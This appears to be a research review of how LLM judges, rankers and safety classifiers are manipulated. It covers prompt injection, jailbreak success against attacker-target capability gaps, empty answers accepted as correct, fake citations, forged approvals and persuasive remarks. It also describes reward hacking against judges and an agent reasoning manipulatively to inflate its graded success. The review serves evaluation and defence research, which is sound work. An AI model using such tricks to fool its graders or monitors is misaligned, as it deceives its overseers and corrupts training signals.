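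False premises are a particular problem for judges, which can reason carefully from a false criterion and still reach the wrong verdict. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) tested attacks of this kind on tasks such as spam detection. The attacks supplied made-up criteria for the verdict instead of a new instruction, and they remained largely effective against defensive prompts.

An evaluator may also read the reasoning of the model it evaluates. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent instructed to reason manipulatively succeeded at its tasks about as often as an ordinary agent. But two judges that read its reasoning overstated its success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

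### Newer models at different effort levels

Extra reasoning helped much less in a test with a stronger attacker. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a language model to write prompt injections and used it against GPT-5.6-Terra on 560 test cases. With ten attempts per case, the attacker succeeded on 48.4% of cases at low reasoning effort, 45.0% at medium and 43.6% at high, a total drop of about 27 cases. They trained the attacker only against medium effort, so one trained against high effort might have eliminated even this difference. However, low effort still allows some reasoning, so the test may cover a narrower range of reasoning than the earlier ones.

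Figures for released products are easy to misread. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, that attacks on the browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking on and no safeguards, and never with thinking off. The zero apparently comes from tests with safeguards, which cut the rate with thinking on to 0.5%, so the difference due to thinking would be half a percentage point, not 31.5.

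### Judges with and without reasoning

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) ran small Qwen3 models as pairwise judges with thinking on and off, then measured how often the verdict stayed the same after changes that shouldn't affect it. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter judge.

| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
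| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming a supposed author, such as ChatGPT | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Adding a demographic label | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Lengthening the worse answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking made the judge more consistent in every row. It also raised accuracy on difficult chat comparisons from 60% to 79%, so the judge may have been harder to sway because it more often identified the better answer. Even with thinking, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge scored below 50% on these comparisons, worse than guessing.

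Reasoning leaves some biases in place and may add others. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were more robust than ordinary ones on factual questions but still favoured answers that appealed to authority or popularity. Text that imitated reflection, such as a pause to reconsider, also swayed their verdicts. The study compared different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the differences.

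*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested how well several models could pick out 159 attacks among 929 prompts. Every model had a lower F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, with thinking on than with it off. But the thinking budgets were small, and even with thinking off, the models had to write an analysis of the prompt and criticise their own draft verdict before deciding. The test therefore measures the effect of adding thinking to this written reasoning, and gives little evidence about judges that answer immediately.

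The benefit of extra reasoning also varies between models on ordinary grading. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro about four times as much reasoning, and its agreement with the reference grades stayed at 84%. GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at its lowest reasoning setting to 84% at its highest. A judge that gains no accuracy from more reasoning might still become harder to manipulate, but there is less reason to expect it.

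A preliminary experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found a similar difference in susceptibility to bias. A mandate to pursue profit skewed o4-mini's decisions by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but only 3 at high effort. Three models that had resisted the mandate in an earlier experiment resisted it at every effort level, so there was little bias for extra reasoning to reduce.

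### When more thinking has helped

Extra reasoning has helped most when the model had a clear rule to apply, such as ignoring a marked block of text or checking a sum. The model also had to be capable enough to do the task and understand the attacked input, which sometimes required adversarial training first. Extra reasoning helped little when the policy was vague, and it could backfire when the attacker controlled what the model thought about or when a passing mistake could leak a secret or trigger an action.

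An LLM judge can meet most of these conditions if it has a precise rubric, keeps its reasoning private and can't act before it gives its verdict. The evidence for judges is weaker than for o1, because Jayarao and colleagues used fixed cues while some of OpenAI's attackers adapted to the model. A judge faces more pressure when it is used to train other models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges needed high enough reasoning effort to train other models well, but that an eight-billion-parameter model could still learn to fool much stronger judges.

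## Experiments that vary the attacker's capability

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the target. GPT-Red, for example, found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in far more scenarios than people did. A test with a single attacker can rank several targets, but the ranking might not hold against a better attacker.

The advances that improve evaluators also improve the models that people use against them, but the two sides don't have to improve at the same pace. A company might keep the same judge for a year so that scores stay comparable, while the people being graded could switch to a better model the day it is released. The judge would then become easier to manipulate.

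### Measuring the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) varied the capability of both attacker and target across more than 500 pairs. Language models replaced human red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it. Each attacker wrote jailbreaks in ordinary language and adjusted its approach based on the target's replies, using methods such as PAIR and Crescendo. The researchers first fine-tuned open models to remove their safety training, because a capable model that refused to write jailbreaks would have looked like a weak attacker.

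They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. To compare two models, they converted each score s to log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), and subtracted:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is positive when the attacker scores higher. An attacker with 73% and a target with 50% have a gap of about 1. Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a curve for each target, where ASR is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded:

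logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The median fit has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker as capable as its target would therefore succeed about 31% of the time. To succeed half the time, an attacker would need a gap of about 0.46, so against a target that scores 70%, it would have to score about 79%.

In the paper, more capable models were better attackers, with a rank correlation above 0.84 between a model's exam score and its average success rate. Success also dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. On the median curve, the success rate is 72% when the attacker leads by one unit, 31% when the two are level and 7% when the attacker trails by one unit. The decline is smooth, with no sudden change where the target overtakes the attacker.

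### Two predictions

The table applies the median curve to hypothetical exam scores.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.85 | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 31% |
| 70% | 84.5% | −0.85 | 9% |
| 84.5% | 70% | 0.85 | 66% |

In the first three rows, the target becomes more capable while the attacker stays the same, and the success rate falls from 66% to 9%. Human red-teamers with fixed skills are in the same position as this attacker, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that such red-teamers may become ineffective against future models. A developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that a model is safe because their attacks failed.

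Between the first row and the last, the target improves from 50% to 70% and the attacker from 70% to 84.5%, which leaves the gap and the predicted success rate unchanged. If only the attacker had improved, the predicted rate would have risen to about 90%. Systems already in use face this risk as better open models appear.

### How far to trust the curve

Each curve describes one target facing many attackers, so it is good evidence about the effect of changing the attacker but weaker evidence about the effect of changing the target. The first prediction in the table assumes that a stronger target would have the same k and b as a weaker one. Other experiments give reason to doubt this, because Crescendo and the reasoning-based attack from Sachdeva and colleagues both tended to work better on more capable models. If more capable targets have a higher b because they can follow the attack, the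 fall would be smaller than predicted.

Safety training also affects b, and it differs between model families. If one developer's training lowers b by 1, the effect on the median curve is the same as reducing the attacker's exam score from 70% to about 57%. Two targets with the same score could therefore differ greatly in robustness, and a comparison across families could mistake the effect of heavier safety training for that of capability. The right value of b for judges is unknown, because overrating a bad essay isn't a failure to refuse a request.

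The fit was weak for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable targets. Probably few of the attackers were much stronger than these models, so there was little data on the upper part of their curves. Newer models have since overtaken them, so a prediction for a current judge would extend the curve from the region where it fits worst. Panfilov and colleagues called the relationship a scaling law in their paper's original title, but in the 2026 revision they changed "laws" to "trends", which suits the evidence better.

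The measured gap is also less reliable when exam scores are high. In log-odds, going from 95% to 97% counts as much as going from 50% to 63%, so a few questions with faulty answer keys could shift the gap as much as a real difference in ability.

Grading errors matter most when few attacks succeed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that an automated grader counted one target's structured refusals as compliance. If a grader made this mistake on 20% of refusals, a true success rate of 9% would appear as 27%. This would hide much of the drop in success rate predicted for a stronger target, or show it only for targets whose refusals the grader could recognise.

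The curve also covers only attackers that work through conversation, not gradient-based searches such as GCG, which don't depend on the attacker's exam score. Someone with access to a judge's weights could use such a search even if the judge were far more capable than any model they could run.

### What makes a model a good attacker

Third, Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with scores on its technical parts. They take this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. A model that understands people might well be better at these attacks than one with mainly technical strengths, because the attacker has to guess how the target will react, invent a believable context and decide when to press further.

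But the correlation doesn't show that social skill makes attacks succeed. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so the social-science score could partly reflect size or general fluency. Heavy training on maths might also raise a model's technical scores without making it a better attacker, which would weaken the correlation between technical scores and attack success even if persuasion played no part. Answering exam questions about psychology is also different from persuading anyone. Ye and colleagues found that absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones, which suggests that some attacks succeed without a good argument.

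Technical skill appears to matter more in a different kind of attack, prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), several models wrote prompt injections against Gemini 4 Argon, a much newer target than any in Panfilov and colleagues' study. The attackers all used the same fixed database of strategies, and none could see the target's reasoning. Models that scored higher on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in source code, were generally better attackers.

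Gemini 4 Argon was also one of the attackers. It was better than the weaker ones at making the planted action look like a step that the user's task required, and at rewording an injection so that it didn't arouse suspicion. The first skill depends on understanding how software tasks fit together and the second is closer to persuasion, so the type of attack may determine which skill predicts success. This experiment supports the finding that stronger models attack better, but it can't confirm the curve, because it tested the attackers against a single target and used prompt injections instead of jailbreaks.

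Training a model to attack gives more direct evidence about cause. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trained attackers with reinforcement learning. They became more effective even at harmful goals absent from training, and the improvement held when a separate set of detectors replaced the LLM judge that had supplied the rewards. Such training could leave a model's exam score nearly unchanged, and a capability gap based on exam scores would then underestimate the attacker.

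Extra computation can have the same effect. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker with fixed weights succeeded more often when it could query the defender more times. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes an attacker made up of many 1.2-billion-parameter models that run on consumer hardware, share a memory and evolve over generations. Each model is weak, but together they try a wider variety of attacks. The paper argues that capability belongs to the model and its surrounding software together, so a single model's exam score can't measure it.

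### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

Debate experiments resemble a judge's situation more closely than jailbreak experiments do. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, often a weaker model, decides between them. Researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

As *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) recounts, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges reach more accurate conclusions, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved accuracy further. This looks like the reverse of the jailbreak result, in which a stronger attacker does more damage. Unlike a jailbreak attacker, a debater has an opponent of similar ability that can point out its errors, so greater skill on both sides can favour the correct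 answer.

That depends on the truth being easier to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that it usually was, since models were most persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments. A judge that rewards elaborate reasoning for its own sake might favour the wrong side.

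A debate may also add little to what the judge could work out alone, so Kenton and colleagues (2024) included a baseline in which the judge saw the question and the possible answers but no debate. Debate did better than this baseline when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, though only modestly.

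Two papers disagree about whether debate helps weak judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when weaker language models judge stronger ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared 507 people with language models in more than 40 experiments, using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and found that the people, but not the weaker models, corrected their judgments. The papers may disagree because the second study gave its language models simulated beliefs, some of them deliberately wrong, so the debate had to change a judge's mind as well as inform it. People who began with low confidence gained the most from debate, and a weak model told to hold a belief may not treat it as uncertain in the same way.

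### A single adviser

An essay's author usually faces no opponent, and even when a judge compares two essays, neither author can rebut the other. The closest arrangement in debate research is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. A more persuasive consultant can do harm as easily as good, since nobody else has a reason to expose a false claim.

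*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested a strong judge, GPT-4o, and a weak one, Qwen-2.5-7B, on claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Both judges became more accurate when a consultant argued for the correct answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4o's greater capability therefore didn't prevent it from being misled.

The GPT-4o judge did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while the Qwen judge was equally influenced by both. If GPT-4o was discounting poor arguments, a weak consultant would find it harder to manipulate, but a strong one could still have considerable influence. Qwen lacks this protection, since even a weak consultant could sway it.

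Debate made both judges more stable, especially Qwen. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the stronger judge, depended more than Qwen's on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. The experiment can't show that capability caused any of these differences, because it compared only two judges, which came from different developers and were trained differently. GPT-4o may also have known more about Covid-19 and climate change beforehand, which would make it a better judge of the advice on these topics without making it harder to persuade in general.

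## Tests of LLM judges and rankers with prepared attacks

Most of the evidence so far comes from chatbots, agents and simple classifiers. Researchers have also attacked judges and rankers directly, usually with texts written in advance and used unchanged against every model. In several of these tests, larger evaluators were easier to manipulate, whereas Howe and colleagues found that larger safety-trained chat models were harder to jailbreak. The best judges of 2026 almost always ignore a planted instruction, but false evidence can still change their verdicts.

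### Empty answers

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that had the correct answer and only had to check whether a submission matched it. They gave these judges ten submissions that contained no answer. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were generic openings to a solution, in four languages. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that a judge could be fooled this way when a model in training began to write little except such openings, because its judge rewarded them.

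The judge saw a question, the reference answer and the empty submission, and had to reply yes or no. The roughly 18,000 questions came from five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. An empty submission is never correct, so a perfect judge would have a false positive rate (FPR) of zero.

| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR for any submission and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
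| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. The last column matters more to an attacker, who can choose whichever submission works best. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected most of the empty submissions but accepted a blank space on more than half of the questions in one mathematics benchmark.

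General carelessness doesn't explain the high rate for Qwen2.5-72B. On real answers, its verdicts matched those of human graders with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.)

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate (FPR) was lowest for the smallest model, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Comparing only two sizes could therefore suggest that size helps (3 and 7 billion) or hurts (7 and 72 billion).

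The smallest model had a low FPR, but its kappa with human graders was 0.10, so its verdicts on real answers were close to useless. Even a judge that rejected every answer would have an FPR of zero. From 1.5 billion parameters upwards, kappa stayed between 0.80 and 0.88 while the FPR rose and fell. Agreement with human graders on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to how easily an empty answer could fool these models.

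Model family mattered more than size in some comparisons. Llama 3 8B accepted six times as many empty submissions as Qwen2.5-7B, while the two Llama models' acceptance rates differed by only four percentage points. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges, but they base that advice mainly on the Qwen2.5 series.

### Judges that solve the question themselves

A 72-billion-parameter model accepted a colon as the answer to a maths problem. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution. If the two match, the judge marks the submission correct, even though it contains no answer. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this instead of following its instructions.

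The paper suggests that the 0.5-billion-parameter model may compare the texts literally and say no whenever they look different. The 1.5- and 3-billion models may notice a rough resemblance, such as a shared unit or symbol, but lack the skill to check it. On this account, the 7- and 14-billion models can compare two answers properly but don't often try to solve the question.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea about large models by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. The table gives average false positive rates (FPRs).

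| Benchmark | 72B with question | 72B without | 7B with question | 7B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH (secondary-school maths) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The change nearly eliminated the problem in mathematics, as the hypothesis predicts. On NaturalReasoning, however, the 72-billion-parameter model still accepted half of the empty submissions when it had no question to solve, so there must also be another cause.

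The hypothesis also cannot be the whole explanation, because the wording of the submission mattered too much. On the same AIME problems, the 72-billion-parameter model's FPR ranged from 13% to 91% across the ten empty submissions. A judge that only compared the reference with its own solution would accept all ten about equally often.

Zhao and colleagues then told the judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, the same as the larger model's rate without reasoning.

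The self-solving hypothesis could explain this too. A 7-billion-parameter model probably can't solve many of these problems when it has to answer immediately. When it can write out its working, it solves them and may then make the same mistake as the larger model. If so, the smaller model originally resisted the attack partly because it couldn't solve the problems, and extra reasoning removed that protection. Reasoning helps a judge only if the judge uses it to examine the submission.

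Developers should leave the question out when the reference answer is enough to grade by. It often is when the answer is a number, but with an open-ended answer, the judge may need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Targeted training worked better than any change to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, each labelled as wrong, to a set of 160,000 graded answers. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten test submissions. After training on this set, the 7-billion-parameter judge had an average false positive rate of 0.1%, and its agreement with human graders (kappa) rose from 0.80 to 0.90.

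Most of this improvement came from training on ordinary grading examples. An earlier 7-billion-parameter judge, trained only on the 160,000 answers, already had an average FPR of 1.1%. The added sentences made the clearest difference on NaturalReasoning, where they cut the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. Both trained judges also used a different prompt from the untrained model, which may explain some of the difference between them and that model.

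A 32-billion-parameter judge trained in the same way had a false positive rate of 0.8%, slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter judge's. Both rates are so close to zero that the comparison is weak evidence about whether larger judges learn more from such training.

The test also used fixed attacks. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones that resembled the known openings, and some of these fooled GPT-4o on up to half of the GSM8K questions. They report these results only for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how well the trained judges would resist someone who searched for weaknesses in them.

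### Persuasion added to wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding a persuasive remark to a wrong maths solution would raise the scores 14 LLM judges gave it. They took up to 100 problems from each of five benchmarks and 40 from a sixth, and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Each judge scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without the remark.

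The remarks used seven techniques. Three were claims that the judge had approved similar work before, that most people agreed with the solution, and that an expert had checked it. The other four were flattering the judge, asking for fairness in return for the author's effort, appealing to pity, and telling the judge that a logical model would naturally approve.

Score increases were common but small. In the four judges that Hwang and colleagues analysed most closely, the claim about past approval raised the average score in 22 of 24 tests, by a mean of 3.55% when it worked. Appeals to pity raised it in only 7. Combining two techniques had more effect, raising Qwen2.5-14B's scores by up to 10.6%.

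Ordinary leniency was a much bigger problem than persuasion. GPT-3.5 gave wrong GSM8K solutions an average of 4.40 out of 5 with no persuasion, and the most effective remark raised this by only 0.19, to 4.59. GPT-4o gave the same solutions 3.29, more than a point lower than GPT-3.5 did without persuasion. A wrong solution could still deserve some marks, because the scale also rewarded clear reasoning.

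Hwang and colleagues report that GPT-4o was more susceptible than its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, in their comparison of all 14 judges. They also call GPT-4o the most robust model in their evaluation, but this refers to the four judges in their main analysis, which left out GPT-4o mini.

That second comparison is also weak. Each judge was tested on 42 combinations of technique and benchmark, and Hwang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the average score rose at all. It rose in 14 cases for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-4o mini. If the remarks had no effect, random variation would raise the score in about half the cases, or 21. Over all 42 cases, the remarks lowered scores by an average of 0.7% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for GPT-4o mini.

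However, an attacker who knew which remark worked could gain a little even against a judge that resists most of them. The appeal to the author's effort raised GPT-4o's scores on five of the six benchmarks, by 1.1% to 4.2%, while the claim that most people agreed lowered them on all six. GPT-4o may have treated that claim as a warning sign.

The judge's size had no consistent effect on its resistance to persuasion. The claim about past approval raised Qwen2.5's scores by an average of about 8% at 7 billion parameters, 2% at 14 billion and 4% at 72 billion. Persuasion raised Llama 3.1's scores in 18 of 42 cases at 8 billion parameters and 25 of 42 at 70 billion. These results support the finding that a bigger judge isn't reliably harder to persuade, but they don't support the suggestion that it is easier to persuade.

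Defensive prompts did little. Telling Qwen2.5-14B to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others, and asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the bias because it worked the persuasive claims into its justification. Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen3 judges instead became harder to sway when their thinking mode was on. This might be because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length, while Qwen2.5-14B only had an instruction to reason step by step.

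### Instructions planted in ranked documents

The clearest evidence that larger evaluators can be easier to manipulate comes from rankers. Qian and colleagues published the original experiments in 2025. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended them. Its results for choices among two or four documents differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average.

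Yin and colleagues first had a ranker choose the most relevant document for a search query. They then planted a short instruction in a document it had not chosen, and counted a success if the ranker now put that document first. The instruction was either a direct command to pick the document or a new definition of relevance that the document satisfied. Each condition had 4,096 trials. The table shows success rates for two model families when the instruction was at the end of the document.

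| Ranker | Direct command, two documents | New criterion, two documents | New criterion, four documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 38.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
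| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% |

Larger Gemma models were easier to manipulate in nearly every comparison. The trend was much less consistent for Qwen3. Its smallest model already followed the direct-command attack almost every time, which left little room for larger models to be more vulnerable. With two documents, the new-criterion attack worked far better on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the 8-billion one, but the smallest model again did not fit the trend.

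This attack works only if the ranker understands and applies a new criterion, whereas a direct command only requires it to name a document. This may be why success depended more on model size for this attack than for direct commands in Qwen3. In terms of the two-factor illustration, larger models understood more of the attacks and did not become more resistant to them.

Yin and colleagues also measured ranking quality, because changing one preference doesn't necessarily spoil a whole set of search results. Their metric, nDCG@10, scores the order of the top ten results from 0 to 1. Keyword search picked 100 candidate documents, and the language model reordered them.

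| Ranker | Quality without attack | Average quality under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Gemma-3-1B's score didn't fall, but the model had ranked no better than keyword search alone, which scored 0.51. The 27-billion-parameter model started only slightly above the 4-billion-parameter model and ended much lower, so a better starting point doesn't explain its larger drop. These are worst-case figures, because Yin and colleagues planted the instruction in every candidate labelled irrelevant, while a real author usually controls only a few documents.

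Flan-T5, a Google model, was an exception and resisted almost every attack, with average success rates of about 3%. The version with 3 billion parameters ranked nearly as well as models many times its size. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions and another writes the answer. The other models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues think the design explains the resistance, but Flan-T5 was also trained differently, so the comparison can't separate the effects of design and training. Flan-T5 also failed to produce valid output when asked to sort a whole list, even without an attack.

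In a web-search case study by Qian and colleagues, Llama 3 70B was more robust than Llama 3 8B, contrary to their main finding. Yin and colleagues found a larger loss of quality in Llama-3.3-70B than in two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. But Llama 3.3 is a later generation than Llama 3, so this doesn't show that the case study's result was wrong.

### Judges released in 2026

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that planted instructions had success rates of 25% to 46% against two older leading models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when they were used as judges. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable model under three of the four attacks, so the trend in rankers doesn't apply to every kind of judge.

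The newest large judges do far better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took 300 pairs of answers and added a note to the worse answer in each pair saying that someone had verified it. The prompt told every judge to ignore claims about grading. The last column counts only the verdicts that were correct without the note.

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
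|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, thinking | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, not thinking | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not thinking | 65.6% | 77.3% |
| DReX-Max | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 23.3% |
| Mercury-Decide | 79.7% | 49.0% |

The last three are decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generate no text. They were about equally accurate on JudgeBench, a test of judging ability, but the note reversed none of one model's correct verdicts and half of another's.

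Haiku and Qwen3.5-4B also differed by less than five percentage points in accuracy, but the note was over thirty times as effective against Qwen. Skill at judging can't explain that gap. Training against injections is a more likely reason, although Subramanian didn't test this. Haiku's accuracy even rose with the note, from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because the model treated the note's claim as evidence against the answer.

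These low rates apply to notes written in advance. In the experiments on reasoning time, the trained attacker hijacked GPT-5.6-Terra in nearly half of the test cases. That was a different task, but the result suggests that tests with fixed notes could greatly understate the risk.

Whether larger models are easier to manipulate can depend on how the developer poses the question. Subramanian tested a decision model called Kev at three sizes. When Kev chose between two answers, the note reversed 23% of correct verdicts at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. When it graded each answer separately against a checklist, the rates were 42%, 24% and 16%. The smallest model judged little better than chance, so its rates mean little, but from 4 to 9 billion parameters the rate still rose with the first method and fell with the second.

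A checklist gives the judge specific points to verify, and larger models may be better at keeping to them. The checklist also cut the note's success rate against Jev from 23.3% to 4.9%. Li, Xu and colleagues likewise found in their earlier comparison of judges that robustness depended heavily on the prompt template as well as the model.

Fake citations changed verdicts more often than notes to the judge did. Adding them to the worse answer changed about 30% of verdicts for every text-generating judge, including Opus 5.5 with thinking. This figure overstates how often an author would benefit, because it counts changes in either direction and includes some citations that altered the answer's content. But it is still far above the 0.4% for notes to the judge. A citation contains no instruction for the judge to ignore, and judges are supposed to consider evidence.

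In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared safety judges on several tasks, including screening requests for harm and spotting phishing emails. They sent each judge the same attacks under the same policy, with 100 harmful requests or phishing emails per attack, and counted only the items the judge had flagged before the attack. The table shows the share of these items that got through under two of the strongest attacks.

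| Judge | Harmful requests, reworded to ask only for a general explanation | Phishing emails with forged approval from earlier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.3 | 15–28% | 8–11% |

GPT-6 Astra, the newer of the two OpenAI models, was no harder to manipulate than GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking of the judges also changed with the task, with Jev doing best on harmful requests and the open-weight GLM models on phishing.

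The high rates in the middle column don't necessarily show mistakes. A general explanation of why people do something harmful may be safe to give, so letting the reworded request through could be the right decision. The phishing results are clearer evidence of mistakes, since a forged approval doesn't make an email less fraudulent.

Li and colleagues suggest that Jev resists attacks when it can check a clear rule but not when it must weigh many cues together. The forgeries that worked with phishing emails never got a harmful request past it. Models built only for safety don't necessarily resist attacks better. Llama Guard 3, an older safety classifier, missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged once a sentence described them as training examples, a trick that never worked on Jev.

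They also sent each judge the same input more than once without an attack, and the text-generating judges changed their decisions 4.0% to 8.6% of the time. A 5% attack success rate against one of these judges could therefore be random variation, which matters when comparing judges that attacks rarely fool. When the judges screened requests for harm, basic excuses and simple commands to ignore the question succeeded at most 6% of the time, so many of those successes could be noise.

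### Why judges and chat models show different trends

Training is probably the main reason. Larger chat models seem to gain more from safety training, but most of the judges and rankers in these studies were not comparably trained to resist attempts to change their verdicts. Larger chat models without such training are also more vulnerable to many injections, as the Inverse Scaling Prize and Yu and colleagues found.

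The 2026 results fit this explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against a huge number of injected instructions, and the planted note almost never worked on it. That training does less to protect a judge against a fake citation, because the citation looks like ordinary content.

Low capability can also make a chat model look vulnerable and a judge look robust. A weak chat model often fails to recognise a harmful request and answers it, while a weak judge may reject everything or fail to follow the planted instruction. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model often answered harmful questions even without an attack, but the smallest Qwen2.5 judge accepted the fewest empty answers.

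This can explain why the smallest judges look robust, but not why the FPR rose again between the 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, since both judged real answers well. The 72B model's extra ability may have caused the rise by letting it solve the question without properly reading the submission. Safety training wouldn't correct this, because an empty answer contains nothing harmful to refuse.

If training is the main reason for the trend, training judges of several sizes against the same attacks should reverse it. Howe and colleagues' adversarial training of classifiers suggests this, but Zhao and colleagues trained only two sizes of judge, and both resisted the test submissions almost perfectly. Harder attacks, such as false citations, would make any difference between sizes easier to detect.

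## Reinforcement learning against an LLM judge

Unlike a prepared attack, which stays the same for every judge, a model trained on a judge's scores changes in response to them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, including any that the judge wrongly accepts. As the model in training (often called the policy) writes more of these answers, it receives more undeserved rewards, which make it write them more often still. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it doesn't require the model to know anything about the judge or intend to deceive. The empty answers studied by Zhao and colleagues first became common this way, in a training run that collapsed.

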